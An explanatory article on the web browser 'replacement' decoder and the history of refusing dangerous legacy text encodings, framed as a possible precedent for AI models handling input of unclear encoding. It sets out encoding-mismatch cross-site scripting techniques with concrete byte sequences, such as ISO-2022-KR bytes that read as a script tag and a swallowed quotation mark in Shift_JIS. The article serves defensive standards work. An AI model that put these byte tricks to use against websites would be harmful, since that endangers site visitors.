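# The replacement decoder in web browsers, and whether AI models should refuse input whose encoding is unclear

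## What goes wrong when two programs read the same bytes differently?

The replacement decoder is the part of a web browser that handles pages in a few old text encodings. It discards the page's content and shows the reader a single character, �. Browser makers adopted it because attackers could exploit text that a web server interpreted one way and a browser another. Language models also receive text whose encoding is unclear, and whether they should refuse it is an open question. How far the browser rule can serve as a precedent depends on the problem it solves, and understanding that problem requires some background on how computers store text.

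### Bytes, encodings and labels

A file or network message is a series of bytes, each a number from 0 to 255. Programmers usually write a byte as two hexadecimal digits, often with the prefix 0x, so 60 becomes 0x3C. An encoding is a rule that maps characters to bytes and back. ASCII, the ancestor of most encodings on the web, has only 128 characters. O'Reilly's *Character Encodings* lists them as the upper- and lower-case Latin letters, the digits and some extras. HTML uses those extras for much of its syntax. The byte 0x3C is the angle bracket `<` that opens an HTML tag, and 0x22 is the quotation mark `"` that begins and ends a piece of data.

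ASCII uses only half of the 256 byte values and lacks characters that most of the world's languages need. According to *Historical charsets and encodings*, between 1950 and 2000 each manufacturer and each operating system made up for this with its own 8-bit encoding, designed for its users' languages. One of these is Windows-1252, for Western European languages. Chinese, Japanese and Korean have far more than 256 characters, so their encodings use two or more bytes for a character. UTF-8 came later and covers every character in Unicode, the universal character set.

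Bytes do not usually show which encoding produced them, so a page or server declares its encoding with a label, such as "utf-8" or "iso-2022-kr". The browser then picks the matching decoder, the procedure that turns the bytes into characters. Where bytes are invalid in that encoding, the decoder inserts the Unicode replacement character, � (U+FFFD).

The rules for decoding web pages come from the WHATWG (Web Hypertext Application Technology Working Group), which employees of Apple, Mozilla and Opera founded in 2004, according to MDN's *WHATWG*. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, the organisations behind the major browser engines, later drew up its governance structure and announced it in WHATWG's *Further working mode changes*. WHATWG's *Encoding*, usually cited as the Encoding Standard, defines the decoders. It lists 40 encodings, with every label that browsers must accept for each, and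 forbids browsers to support any others. The group's separate HTML Standard covers how a browser chooses an encoding for a page and then passes the bytes to these decoders. Its chapter *Parsing HTML documents* tells browser makers to follow the decoders' rules for invalid bytes exactly, because differences between programs can let attackers inject scripts.

A decoder that meets faulty bytes can continue or stop, and the Encoding Standard provides for both. In "replacement" mode, which browsers use for HTML pages, the decoder writes U+FFFD in place of the fault and goes on to the next bytes. In "fatal" mode it returns an error and leaves the matter to the program that called it. (Replacement mode works with any encoding and repairs single faults; the replacement decoder gives up on the whole page.)

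Security engineers say a system fails closed when it refuses input that it cannot be sure of interpreting safely, and fails open when it carries on with a guess. MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues software weaknesses, uses a narrower definition in *Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open')*, where a design fails open if, on an error, it falls back to a state less secure than other available options. By that definition, carrying on is a weakness only when a safer option was available.

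### Nine bytes with two meanings

In cross-site scripting (XSS), an attacker plants a script in a page that a website serves to other people, and their browsers run the script as if it were the site's own. MITRE traces all variants to one weakness, the site's failure to make user input harmless before putting it into a page.

Sites usually guard against this with a filter that looks for dangerous characters, above all `<`, and removes them or makes them harmless. But which characters the bytes represent depends on the encoding. In October 2009, during a mailing-list discussion of which encodings the HTML specification should discourage, *Superset encodings* (Taylor, 2009) gave a nine-byte example: 0E 3C 73 63 72 69 70 74 3E.

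The example uses ISO-2022-KR. *Korean Character Encoding for Internet Messages* (Choi, Chon and Park, 1993) specifies this Korean encoding for e-mail. Text in ISO-2022-KR starts as ASCII. The control byte 0x0E, "shift out", switches to Korean, and each following pair of bytes stands for one character until the byte 0x0F, "shift in", switches back. In Windows-1252, every byte is one character, and bytes below 0x80 always have their ASCII meaning.

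| Bytes | Read as ISO-2022-KR | Read as windows-1252 |
|---|---|---|
| 0E | switch to Korean | an invisible control character |
| 3C 73 | 숍 | `<` `s` |
| 63 72 | 訊 | `c` `r` |
| 69 70 | 昱 | `i` `p` |
| 74 3E | 穿 | `t` `>` |

Suppose that a Korean discussion site uses ISO-2022-KR throughout, and an attacker posts the comment 숍訊昱穿, choosing the characters for their reading in the table's second column. The site's filter reads them as shown in the first column, as one Hangul syllable and three Hanja (Chinese characters used in Korean). It finds no angle bracket, so it lets the comment through. The server then sends the page with the correct label, "iso-2022-kr".

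A visitor's browser does not support that encoding; Taylor named Chrome as one that lacked it when last checked. The browser falls back on windows-1252 and reads the bytes as shown in the second column, where the comment is the tag `<script>`. The leading control character does not prevent this, because the WHATWG HTML Standard counts it as an error but has the parser keep it and continue. The browser then treats everything up to the next closing script tag as program code. Falling back on EUC-KR, the default the HTML Standard suggests for users in Korea, would produce the same tag, because EUC-KR also gives lone bytes below 0x80 their ASCII meaning.

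Taylor's bytes are a shortened example. In the full encoding, Choi and colleagues require a line to announce the Korean character set with a four-byte sequence before the first shift out, and each Korean passage to end with a shift in. A program that reads the full version as windows-1252 gets two more control characters and the harmless string `$)C`, but the tag is still intact. Choi and colleagues also write that the encoding is for exchanging Korean messages and that any other use is inappropriate, and their "Security Considerations" section states only that the memo does not discuss security. That was perhaps reasonable in 1993 for mail between people who all had Korean software. The trouble began when the encoding was used on web pages, where an angle bracket can start a program and the author does not choose the reader's software.

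The mismatch can also occur when the browser knows more encodings than the site does. Ian Hickson, who was then editing the HTML specification, described such a case in a reply to Taylor and others in the same *Superset encodings* thread (Hickson, 2009). The site reads the attacker's bytes as harmless text, and a naive filter passes them. The browser then detects that the bytes could be in another encoding, switches to it, and finds a script element. To avoid the danger, a browser therefore had to read the bytes as the site had read them, which it could not ensure simply by supporting more or fewer encodings.

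### Encodings that reuse ASCII bytes

In ISO-2022-KR, as in the other encodings in that discussion, bytes that mean ordinary letters or punctuation in ASCII can mean something else. Such encodings are usually called ASCII-incompatible. Zack Weinberg, arguing over the wording of advice to web authors, defined them as encodings in which the byte values from 00 to 7F do not always stand for the first 128 characters of Unicode, and added that this had long been a source of security holes.

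Taken literally, that test is too broad, because it also covers Shift_JIS, a common Japanese encoding that uses some ASCII-range bytes as the second half of a two-byte character. The WHATWG Encoding Standard therefore narrows the definition to encodings in which an ASCII byte can change meaning with no leading byte before it. In Shift_JIS, a byte such as 0x5C loses its ASCII meaning only directly after a byte of 0x81 or higher, which marks the start of a pair. In ISO-2022-KR, a single control byte changes the meaning of everything up to the next switch, and the 3C in Taylor's example is itself the first byte of its pair. A program that misses the control byte misreads the whole passage as plain ASCII.

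An earlier draft of the HTML specification, preserved in Validator.nu's *Yet more tinkering of the ASCII-compatible definition* (2009), classed the ISO-2022 family of encodings as ASCII-compatible because it ignored the second and later bytes of multi-byte sequences. But the same revision included an instruction to authors not to use these encodings because of the potential for XSS.

The Encoding Standard describes another way to cause a mismatch. An attacker plants carefully chosen text in a page, then persuades the reader to override the page's encoding from a browser menu, which turns the text into a script. For this reason, the standard supports no ASCII-incompatible encodings except ISO-2022-JP and UTF-16, which it keeps because too many existing pages need them, and it encourages browser makers to leave out the menu.

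### The swallowed quotation mark

Two programs that agree on which encoding to use can still read the same bytes differently if they handle errors in that encoding differently. The security researcher Yosuke Hasegawa reported a fault of this kind in Firefox. His report, *Universal XSS likely with MultiByte charset (e.g. japanese sites)* (2011), shows it with only two bytes, 0x82 0x22.

In Shift_JIS, 0x82 is the first byte of a two-byte character. The second byte must be between 0x40 and 0x7E or between 0x80 and 0xFC, so 0x82 followed by 0x22, the quotation mark, is invalid. Firefox replaced both bytes with a single �, so the quotation mark disappeared.

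The loss matters in JSON, a data format in which quotation marks show where each piece of text begins and ends. Suppose a record contains the fields `"name":"X","city":"Y"`, and an attacker ends the name with a stray 0x82. The server writes the closing quotation mark after the name as usual, but Firefox drops it. The name then runs on to the next quotation mark, which was meant to open the word "city", and from there each mark that should open a piece of text closes one, and vice versa. Y ends up outside the quotation marks, where it can be code if the attacker supplied it too.

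Hasegawa was concerned about theft, because an attacker who controlled one field could read the data's secret contents from another site. Mozilla's *Potential XSS against sites using Shift-JIS* (2011) rated the impact as high and said that, depending on the page, an attacker might steal data or inject script. In the discussion under Hasegawa's report, one participant noted that sites would be safe only if they checked that their input contained legal Shift_JIS pairs, which few sites are likely to have done. Opera had the fault, but Chrome and the then-current Internet Explorer did not, so the same page could be safe in one browser and unsafe in another.

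Mozilla's developers withdrew the first version of the repair because it undid an older fix for a page that relied on the illegal pair 0x81 0x20 displaying as a dot. A participant pointed out that the page no longer existed and argued that security should not give way to something so old. Mozilla released the corrected Firefox in November 2011. A later commenter complained that they had warned Mozilla in March 2009 about attacks through Shift_JIS and a second Japanese encoding, and had got no response.

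Hasegawa had asked for the behaviour that Firefox already showed with UTF-8, where a leading byte followed by a quotation mark gave � and then the quotation mark. The WHATWG Encoding Standard now requires this for multi-byte encodings, so that an illegal combination doesn't remove an ASCII character. When the second byte of a failed pair is ASCII, the decoder puts it back into the input, reports an error for the first byte alone, and reads the second byte again. For 0x82 0x22 the output is � followed by `"`. The one exception is the Chinese encoding gb18030, whose decoder can lose a single ASCII byte at the very end of the input. Under the decoder's steps that byte can only be a digit, so no delimiter can be lost.

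Even this rule protects only programs that use the same table of characters. Nita (2019) reported a case to the standard's maintainers in which a server and a browser both used Big5, an encoding for traditional Chinese with many extended versions. Some of these versions assign a character to the pair 83 5C, but the standard's version does not. A server with an extended table reads 83 5C 22 as one Chinese character and a closing quotation mark. A browser that follows the standard finds no character for the pair, writes �, and puts back the 5C, which is a backslash in ASCII. In JSON, a backslash before a quotation mark makes the mark part of the string. The browser therefore reads past the intended end of the string, much as Firefox did in 2011, and this time the rule against swallowing bytes is part of the cause. Nita wanted the decoder to replace the whole pair. The browser would then end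 the string where this server does, but it would disagree with a server whose table lacks the character and which reads 5C as a backslash.

Unreadable text itself did little harm in any of these cases. If server and browser both turn a stray 0x82 into � and both keep the quotation mark, the visitor only sees an ugly character. But both programs can read Taylor's nine bytes without producing a �, so a check for undecodable input would pass them. The danger comes only when the programs disagree about a character that affects how the page is parsed, such as a quotation mark. Browsers show the byte 0x80 under the label "latin1" as a euro sign and some other software rejects it, but the usual result is just a garbled price.

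Using UTF-8 everywhere removes the problem, because every program then applies the same table and the same rules for errors, and a byte below 0x80 always represents its ASCII character.

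## What does the replacement decoder do, and why was it added?

UTF-8 removes the problem only for sites that use it, so browsers still have to handle pages with older encoding labels. For six labels, the WHATWG Encoding Standard requires the browser to discard the page and show a single �.

### The algorithm

The standard defines each decoder as a handler, a routine that a loop calls once for every byte. When no bytes are left, the loop passes the handler an end-of-input marker. The handler can return characters, an error, an instruction to continue, or "finished". In replacement mode, the loop writes � for an error and continues. If the handler returns "finished", the loop closes the output and stops, even if bytes remain.

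The replacement decoder's handler keeps one flag, which starts as false and records whether it has already returned an error. On each call it runs these steps:

1. If the input has ended, return "finished".
2. If the flag is false, set it to true and return an error.
3. Return "finished".

| Input | First call | Second call | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty file | input has ended: finished | none | nothing |
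| One byte | error, shown as � | input has ended: finished | � |
| Page of 50,000 bytes | error, shown as � | flag is true: finished | � |

On the long page, the decoder never reaches the last 49,998 bytes. For the two it does receive, it checks only whether there is a byte, not which byte it is, so a Korean poem and an attacker's script produce the same output.

Browser code is about as short. Mozilla's version, written in Rust, stores only a true-or-false value called "emitted" and needs room for one character of output, however long the input. When Jiewen Tan added the decoder to WebKit, the engine of Apple's Safari, the tests fed it the text "ABCabc123" and one more byte under five of the labels. *Implement "replacement" codec* (Tan, 2016) records that each test produced a single U+FFFD, although nine of the ten bytes were ordinary letters and digits.

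In the Encoding Standard's fatal mode, which is meant for XML, the decoder returns an error to the calling program on the first byte and produces no output.

A page can avoid the decoder only by beginning with a byte order mark, two or three bytes that identify the text as UTF-8 or UTF-16. Under the standard, browsers check for this mark before they apply the label, and they follow the mark if the two disagree because it has proved more accurate on existing pages. A page that declares "iso-2022-kr" but begins with EF BB BF, the UTF-8 mark, therefore displays normally.

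### The labels that trigger it

| Label | What it names |
|---|---|
| `iso-2022-kr`, `csiso2022kr` | ISO-2022-KR, the Korean e-mail encoding in Taylor's example |
| `iso-2022-cn`, `iso-2022-cn-ext` | two Chinese encodings of the same family |
| `hz-gb-2312` | HZ, a Chinese encoding that began in e-mail and on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups |
| `replacement` | the replacement encoding itself |

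A browser ignores case and surrounding spaces when it compares a label with this list, but otherwise the match must be exact. The label "iso2022kr", without hyphens, is not on the list, so the browser treats it as unknown and chooses an encoding by other means.

The browser refuses a page when it recognises the label of an encoding that the standard considers too dangerous to use, never because the encoding is in doubt. If a misconfigured server labels a page of plain English "iso-2022-kr", the page disappears, though almost any decoder would have read it correctly. The browser would also refuse the page if the label were certainly correct. If a page really is in ISO-2022-KR but has no label, the replacement decoder plays no part, and the browser has to find an encoding some other way.

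The last label in the table, "replacement", was added later than the others. Tan's code accepted the five old names but not this one, which Tan regarded as a convenience for writing the specification. In November 2016 Anne van Kesteren, who edits the standard, was "certainly open to adding it", writing that nobody had really discussed making it a label and that doing so would simplify the system a little (van Kesteren, 2016). The following year van Kesteren (2017) asked WebKit to accept it too, in *Support replacement as label for the replacement encoding*.

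### Scripts, forms and addresses

A script can also fetch bytes and decode them itself with a JavaScript object called TextDecoder, which takes an encoding label. If the label is one of the six, TextDecoder throws a RangeError when the script creates the decoder, before it passes in any bytes. The error stops the script unless the programmer has written code to handle it.

TextDecoder throws a RangeError for labels it does not know as well as for dangerous encodings. When loading a page, a browser refuses dangerous encodings but guesses the encoding if it does not know the label. The standard gives no reason for the difference. A likely one is that a programmer can catch the error and try another label, whereas someone opening a web page can do little with an error message about encodings.

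Browsers also convert characters into bytes, usually in the page's own encoding, for instance when someone submits a form or when a web address contains non-ASCII characters. The replacement encoding has no encoder, so the standard substitutes UTF-8, and the refusal applies only to decoding. Tan's tests check the substitution with the non-breaking space, which becomes C2 A0, its UTF-8 form, under all five old labels.

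### Support, drop or refuse

Browser makers had three ways to treat a label such as "iso-2022-kr". They could support the encoding, drop it so that the label became unknown, or keep recognizing the label but refuse to decode any text that carried it. Taylor's nine bytes, 0E 3C 73 63 72 69 70 74 3E, give a different result in each case.

| Treatment of "iso-2022-kr" | Taylor's bytes become | An honest Korean page becomes |
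|---|---|---|
| Support | 숍訊昱穿 | readable |
| Drop, with fallback to windows-1252 | an invisible control character and `<script>` | Latin text intact, Korean turned into Latin letters and punctuation |
| Recognise and refuse | � | � |

Supporting the encoding is safe in this example because the browser reads the comment as the site's filter did. But this depends on the decoder having no faults. The security researcher Masato Kinugawa found that Firefox could duplicate or delete bytes near the 1,024-byte point when it decoded ISO-2022-KR or ISO-2022-CN. Mozilla's *Potential XSS through ISO-2022-KR/ISO-2022-CN decoding issues* (2012) explains that an attacker might pad a page so that the error changed the page's structure and let them inject a script. Mozilla rated the impact moderate and released a fix in April 2012. Supporting an encoding also lets attackers use it in the attack Hickson described,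 in which a browser detects an encoding the site never meant to use.

Removing the dangerous decoder from the browser was the unsafe choice because it doesn't change the sites that use the encoding. Their filters still let Taylor's comment through, and the browser, which no longer recognizes the encoding's label, finds the script tag. By MITRE's definition, the browser has failed open, since it had a safer option. The reader gains little in return because the Korean text is unreadable anyway. For example, a harmless 숍 appears as `<s`.

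Refusal works even when the browser and the server interpret a page differently, because the browser outputs only a single �. With no angle bracket, quotation mark or backslash in the output, no choice of bytes can produce markup. Keeping the Latin text and hiding the rest would be harder, because in these encodings a byte such as 3C may be an angle bracket or half of a Korean character, and a browser needs a working decoder to tell which. Refusal therefore hides all of a harmless page, including the parts that a fallback would have displayed correctly.

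According to the Encoding Standard, the rule prevents attacks that exploit a mismatch between the encodings the server supports and those the client supports. The standard started its list with the encodings that the major browser engines had in common, then removed those that were rarely used legitimately but could be used in attacks. It did not remove encodings for rarity alone. For example, it keeps several single-byte encodings, including IBM866 and ISO-8859-16, although it calls the need for them doubtful.

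### How ISO-2022-KR was removed

Until about 2010, Chrome supported neither ISO-2022-KR nor HZ, and Jungshik Shin, who worked on Chrome's handling of text, had not had a single complaint. In November 2012, on a mailing list of the W3C, a web standards body, Shin (2012) asked why the draft Encoding Standard included the two encodings at all, since both were security risks and extremely rare. ISO-2022-KR had fallen out of favour even in e-mail by the late 1990s. Shin, a Korean speaker, had seen it on web pages only once or twice in twenty years, not counting test pages.

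Shin recalled that Chrome had added both encodings mainly because of the standard. But van Kesteren (2012) replied that the draft was only about a year old and relied partly on Chrome's own list, which already contained both, so there was probably another explanation. The Mozilla developer Henri Sivonen gave one in *Remove the Korean autodetector*, a request to simplify Firefox. He wrote that Chrome had removed ISO-2022-KR because it was so rare, and restored it only because removing it without a replacement encoding allowed cross-site scripting.

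The absence of complaints is good evidence that almost nobody needed the encoding, but it is not evidence about safety. A person whose browser ran an injected script would have had no reason to report a missing Korean encoding.

In response to Shin's proposal, Koji Ishii asked whether the two encodings were also unused outside web pages, for instance in e-mail and television. Lindenberg (2012) asked about web archives of old e-mail, some of which probably copied the bytes of each message straight into a page, as Yahoo Mail and Hotmail had done until a few years earlier. Shin told Ishii that ISO-2022-KR had been out of use for over a decade even in e-mail, though he was less sure about HZ, and offered to collect more statistics. He insisted that the related Japanese encoding, ISO-2022-JP, was still in use and had to stay. Van Kesteren had no objection to removing the other two if browsers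 removed them too.

In January 2013 another Firefox developer, Masatoshi Kimura, formally asked for the ISO-2022-KR encoder to be removed from the standard, in *Remove ISO-2022-KR encoder (or the entire encoding) from the spec* (Kimura, 2013). Firefox could read ISO-2022-KR but not write it, and used UTF-8 when it had to send text from such a page. Kimura did not want to build an encoder just to comply with the standard, and preferred to remove the decoder too.

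The security problem came up in the same thread in February. Kimura pointed out that removing such encodings would affect some types of attack. Weinberg thought it would be unfortunate to keep supporting them just to avoid a "hypothetical attack" that relied on a browser *not* using an old encoding. Van Kesteren then linked to a page that described a further problem with leaving out ISO-2022-KR and noted that Internet Explorer already had it. Nobody in the thread reported a real attack. Weinberg's complaint was fair as long as browsers could only support an encoding or drop it, since browser makers would have had to maintain a decoder forever to prevent attacks that exploited its absence.

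One possible solution was to refuse to decode the text. On 20 February 2013 Sivonen asked Shin on the WHATWG's mailing list whether Chrome would "re-remove" HZ, ISO-2022-KR and ISO-2022-CN if their labels led to a replacement encoding that was safe against cross-site scripting, "instead of making the labels behave as unknown". The idea was still tentative. The Japanese wiki SuikaWiki lists the change that added the replacement encoding to the standard, and the change's title calls it a "trial balloon".

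In August, Shin returned to Kimura's thread and wrote of ISO-2022-KR that "no sane person would use it on the web." He added that the web had to tolerate ISO-2022-JP but no other encoding of that type. Van Kesteren changed the standard the next day, saying that two browser makers were now willing to go ahead. A day later, someone asked whether HZ should be treated the same way.

### HZ and the Firefox count

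HZ was in some ways the worst of the group. It switches to Chinese with two characters that anyone can type, `~{`, and back with `~}`. Pairs of ordinary ASCII bytes between these sequences stand for Chinese characters. ISO-2022-KR switches to Korean with a control byte, which a site can strip from comments without harming ordinary text.

An attacker can therefore put the switch into almost any field that accepts text. If a browser then reads the page as HZ, it can turn the markup after the switch into Chinese characters. A closing quotation mark can vanish, much as it did after the stray 0x82 in Hasegawa's report, but here a check for invalid bytes would not catch the attacker's input because it is legal ASCII. In *Map HZ to the replacement encoding*, Sivonen called HZ the most exploitable encoding that Firefox supported.

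Whether browsers could refuse HZ depended on how many people still needed it, and this time Mozilla measured its use. In Firefox 28, Sivonen removed HZ from the menu of encodings users could choose, limited when one page could inherit it from another, and had the browser count the sessions in which the HZ decoder started. It started in fewer than one session in a million. On 14 April 2014, Sivonen concluded in *Make hz-gb-2312 a label of the replacement encoding* that HZ was of so little use that browser makers should regard it mainly as a means of attack.

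The count began in the same release that removed HZ from the menu, so it missed anyone who would have selected the encoding by hand. It also could not distinguish legitimate pages from attacks or tests, so genuine use was, if anything, lower than the total. Still, the figure was below one in a million, so even a large error would leave HZ use very rare. Shin (2014) agreed within 15 minutes and said that Google's statistics were similar, though he could not remember the number.

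### Adoption by the browsers

Firefox had the decoder before Chrome did. Sivonen was already considering whether to send HZ to it before the Firefox 28 count had produced any results. Chrome added it later, after some argument about how to do so. Joshua Bell of Google had been working on the code since February 2014. In the public review of his first version, *Implement "replacement" text encoding*, a colleague struggled to see why it needed so much code and wanted to remove the encodings completely, by any secure means. Shin then asked what the standard said about an unrecognised label such as "foobar". His question concerned the difference between refusing an encoding and dropping it. A browser can refuse "iso-2022-kr" only if it still recognises the name, so some code has to remain.

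Bell split the work into three smaller changes, and the central one went into Chrome's code on 13 May 2014. In the second version of its description, Bell wrote that the labels concerned "are only used as XSS attack vectors". This slightly overstates the case, given Lindenberg's e-mail archives.

Bell had added HZ to the change during the review of his first version, before the standard required it. Van Kesteren waited to see whether users would object. The change had been in public use since Chrome 37 when, on 3 November 2014, Bell (2014) reported that he had received no complaints and that the change seemed to have "stuck". Van Kesteren (2014) marked the standard as changed sixteen minutes later, and the next day Shin confirmed that he had seen no complaints either. The lack of complaints is better evidence here than it was in 2012, because the only open question was whether anyone would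 miss HZ, and a reader whose page had turned into a single � would almost certainly notice.

Firefox no longer used its old code for ISO-2022-KR and ISO-2022-CN, and Sivonen deleted it in version 33 (*Remove ISO-2022-CN and ISO-2022-KR from m-c*). Firefox followed Chrome only on HZ, which version 35 sent to the replacement decoder about four months after Chrome's change. Sivonen then deleted its HZ code too (*Remove HZ-GB-2312*).

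After the deletions, the developers of Thunderbird, Mozilla's e-mail program, had to decide whether to keep a copy of the code, because their users were the most likely to have old messages in these encodings. In the discussion under Sivonen's *React to the removal of ISO-2022-KR and ISO-2022-CN*, participants could name only two senders, a Sun mail program and Netscape Communicator, which seemed to have used ISO-2022-KR for little more than a year in the late 1990s. One participant doubted that sixteen-year-old archives justified support for dangerous encodings, and Thunderbird 36 dropped them. The developers accepted the loss that Lindenberg had identified because they considered it small.

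WebKit came last, with Tan's change of 28 June 2016. Until then it had failed the shared browser tests for these labels because it still identified such pages as "ISO-2022-KR" or "HZ-GB-2312" where the tests expected "replacement". Brent Fulgham, who reviewed Tan's change, was surprised that WebKit had never handled these labels properly.

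## Why are ISO-2022-JP, UTF-16 and some other risky encodings exempt?

Browsers still decode some risky encodings because existing pages depend on them. ISO-2022-JP switches between character sets in much the same way as its Korean relative, ISO-2022-KR, which browsers refuse. UTF-16 stores most characters as two bytes and is no more compatible with ASCII than either. WHATWG's Encoding Standard keeps ISO-2022-JP and UTF-16 because they are "unfortunately required due to deployed content". It makes other exceptions for different reasons. It retains several old encodings that few pages seem to use, leaves UTF-7 to the browser's fallback, and allows one Chinese decoder to lose a byte at the end of a page.

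### Dangerous encodings that pages still use

Taylor's example also works in UTF-16. Without the opening 0E, the bytes are 3C 73 63 72 69 70 74 3E, which spell `<script>` in windows-1252. The same bytes are four Chinese characters in UTF-16BE, which puts the more significant byte of each pair first, and four different ones in UTF-16LE, which puts it second. No control byte marks the change of meaning, so a filter has nothing to strip out.

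HZ appeared in less than one Firefox session in a million, while *Intent to unship* (Sivonen, 2015) put ISO-2022-JP at 0.05% of sessions in the release version of Firefox, or 500 in a million. ISO-2022-JP was still rare. Japanese websites more often used Shift_JIS or EUC-JP, and nearly every old Cyrillic encoding appeared in more sessions. But an average over all Firefox users understates the harm of refusing ISO-2022-JP, since most of the people affected would be readers of Japanese.

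In the same discussion, Jörg Knobloch, who was fixing Thunderbird's handling of Japanese mail, wrote that ISO-2022-JP was still common in Japanese e-mail, especially in conservative sectors such as banking. This is a better argument for keeping the decoder in a mail program than in a browser. Another participant pointed out that webmail services convert messages on their own servers, so the browser rarely receives the original bytes.

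The count supported the exemption but was not the reason for it, because Shin had already insisted in 2012 that ISO-2022-JP had to stay. The standard gives no figure for UTF-16, only the statement that existing content requires it.

Sivonen cited the 0.05% to argue for removing ISO-2022-JP-2, an extension that only Firefox decoded and that adds Korean, Chinese, Greek and Western European characters. The only reason on record for adding it was that a developer had wanted to, and the only realistic source of such text was Apple's Mail program. Jonas Sicking objected that Firefox users might still miss the extension even though other browsers lacked it, because some sites send different pages to different browsers. Sivonen replied that a site able to vary its encoding could send UTF-8 to everyone. Mozilla had removed the extension by June 2017, so the exemption now covers only the version that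 every browser supports.

### Limits on what the two encodings can do

An ISO-2022-JP decoder starts in ASCII and changes state when it meets an escape sequence, three bytes beginning with 1B, the control character ESC. The standard recognises five of these sequences:

| Escape sequence | Bytes | Meaning of the bytes that follow |
|---|---|---|
| ESC ( B | 1B 28 42 | ASCII |
| ESC ( J | 1B 28 4A | "Roman": as ASCII, except that 5C is ¥ and 7E is ‾ |
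| ESC ( I | 1B 28 49 | half-width katakana, one byte each |
| ESC $ @ and ESC $ B | 1B 24 40 and 1B 24 42 | kanji and other characters, two bytes each |

Any other escape sequence is an error, and the decoder puts the bytes after ESC back into the input so that a quotation mark after a stray ESC is not lost. The bytes 0E and 0F, which ISO-2022-KR uses to switch to Korean and back, are errors in every state. These rules reduce the danger but don't remove it, because after ESC $ B the decoder still reads a quotation mark as half of a Japanese character.

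Browsers also have to encode text as ISO-2022-JP, for instance when someone submits a form on a page in that encoding. Suppose a filter approves a string containing the character ESC followed by `$B`, which is harmless as characters. If the encoder copied ESC into its output as the byte 1B, the next program to decode the text would read those three bytes as a switch to two-byte characters and turn the markup after them into kanji.

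Browsers used to differ in how they handled this case. According to a message in the thread *iso-2022-jp encoder XSS risks* (2015), Internet Explorer and Firefox followed the specification at the time, and Chrome's defence was too weak. Safari stopped one attack but did not protect programs that check a string before encoding it. The message gave two options, which were to treat the control characters specially in all browsers or to accept the risk and advise people against using the encoding.

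The standard's ISO-2022-JP encoder now reports an error for ESC, 0E and 0F, and a browser submitting a form writes `&#65533;`, the numeric code for �, in their place. Most characters that an encoder cannot represent appear as their own code, which for ESC would be `&#27;`. The standard's only stated reason for this exception is "to prevent attacks", presumably because a later program could turn `&#27;` back into ESC.

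The Roman state can also break JavaScript escapes. Some programs substitute an escape such as `\u2603` for a character that the encoder cannot write. If the encoder is in the Roman state then, the backslash will decode as ¥ and the escape will fail. The standard therefore warns against combining this encoder with replacement schemes that rely on a backslash.

UTF-16 has no encoder. Browsers send forms from UTF-16 pages as UTF-8, the same substitution they make for the replacement encoding. If a browser has a menu for overriding a page's encoding, the standard advises leaving UTF-16 out of the menu and disabling the menu on any page the browser has decoded as UTF-16. Disabling the menu stops a reader from switching a UTF-16 page to windows-1252, which could turn Taylor's bytes from four harmless Chinese characters into a script tag. The standard has no such rule for ISO-2022-JP beyond its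 general advice to omit the menu.

### The yen sign and the e-mail bugs

The ISO-2022-JP decoder has one more safeguard, which damages legitimate text. The decoder outputs � when one escape sequence follows another with no text in between.

Unicode's security guidance recommends this because empty passages can hide a word from software that scans the raw bytes. An attacker might write `<`, ESC $ B, ESC ( B and `script>`, in that order. A scan for `<script` would find nothing. A decoder that dropped the two escapes would output a script tag, but the standard's decoder outputs `<�script>`, which is ordinary text in HTML.

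The standard itself gives an example of the harm. ASCII has no yen sign, so to encode ¥ the encoder switches to Roman, writes 5C and returns to ASCII, which makes 1B 28 4A 5C 1B 28 42. If a program encodes ¥ twice and joins the results, the decoder processes them as follows:

| Bytes | What happens | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1B 28 4A | switch to Roman | |
| 5C | yen sign | ¥ |
| 1B 28 42 | switch to ASCII | |
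| 1B 28 4A | switch to Roman, with no text since the last switch: error | � |
| 5C | yen sign | ¥ |
| 1B 28 42 | switch to ASCII | |

Each half decodes correctly by itself, but when joined they decode to ¥�¥. No other encoder in the standard can produce an error in this way.

Mail programs do join text like this. Sivonen (2020), in *No U+FFFD Generation for Zero-Length Content between ISO-2022-JP Escape Sequences*, writes that Gecko, the engine of Firefox and Thunderbird, switched from a conversion library that ignored empty passages, as Internet Explorer did, to one that followed the standard. Users then reported stray � characters in e-mail subject lines and later in message bodies. Mozilla's developers fixed the subject lines by decoding each encoded piece separately and then joining the results. Message bodies remained a problem where the sender's software had joined separately encoded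 text.

Sivonen also argues that the safeguard does not work, because an attacker can hide `<script` from a byte scan without using an empty passage. One ESC ( B after the angle bracket switches from ASCII to ASCII, and because text follows, the decoder reports no error and outputs the tag. Switching between ASCII and Roman hides the word equally well, since the letters are the same in both. Sivonen (2017) made this point three years earlier and asked why the empty passage was worth catching if the other tricks were not.

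To catch them all, the decoder would have to treat every unnecessary switch as an error, and some legitimate encoders may produce unnecessary switches. Sivonen considered a partial version of this and thought it might be unworkable. The paper recommends dropping the safeguard and telling the makers of security software to decode text before inspecting it. Sivonen concedes that scanning the raw bytes would then be meaningless for ISO-2022-JP. But a single escape sequence already defeats such a scan, so the safeguard damages mail while offering little protection.

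The standard has nevertheless kept it. Van Kesteren (2018) decided to "simply document this quirk", and the standard includes the yen example as a warning. Later that year, Sivonen (2018) noticed that the rule matched Unicode's guidance and suggested asking the people who wrote the guidance for their reasons if the matter was reopened.

### Harmless encodings that nobody removed

By contrast, the single-byte encodings are of doubtful use but pose little danger. JordenVerwer (2020), a contributor to the standard's issue tracker, complained that browsers must support IBM866, an old Cyrillic encoding, but must not support IBM437, which is just as harmless and still turns up in text files.

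Sivonen (2020) explained that the list looked arbitrary because it had frozen what the major browsers had in common, "an intersection of semi-arbitrary decisions". Browser makers had added some ISO 8859 encodings only because they belonged to the series. Sivonen thought the standard might have dropped IBM866 and four of the ISO 8859 encodings when it was first written, but that finding out whether it still could was "not worth the trouble". Sivonen did not see this as a reason to add more encodings. Within three days, Rice (2020) was reviewing a note for the standard that explained how the list had come about. The note names seven encodings of doubtful necessity, and the published version adds that there are no plans to remove them.

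There was little urgency to refuse these encodings because their decoder passes every byte below 0x80 through as the matching ASCII character and looks up only the higher bytes in a table. If a server and a browser choose different single-byte encodings, accented or Cyrillic letters come out wrong, but every angle bracket and quotation mark stays in place. Refusing IBM866 would therefore blank a few old pages without preventing the kind of attack Taylor described. For the same reason, browsers could safely drop support for IBM437 without refusing it.

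### UTF-7 and the labels that browsers ignore

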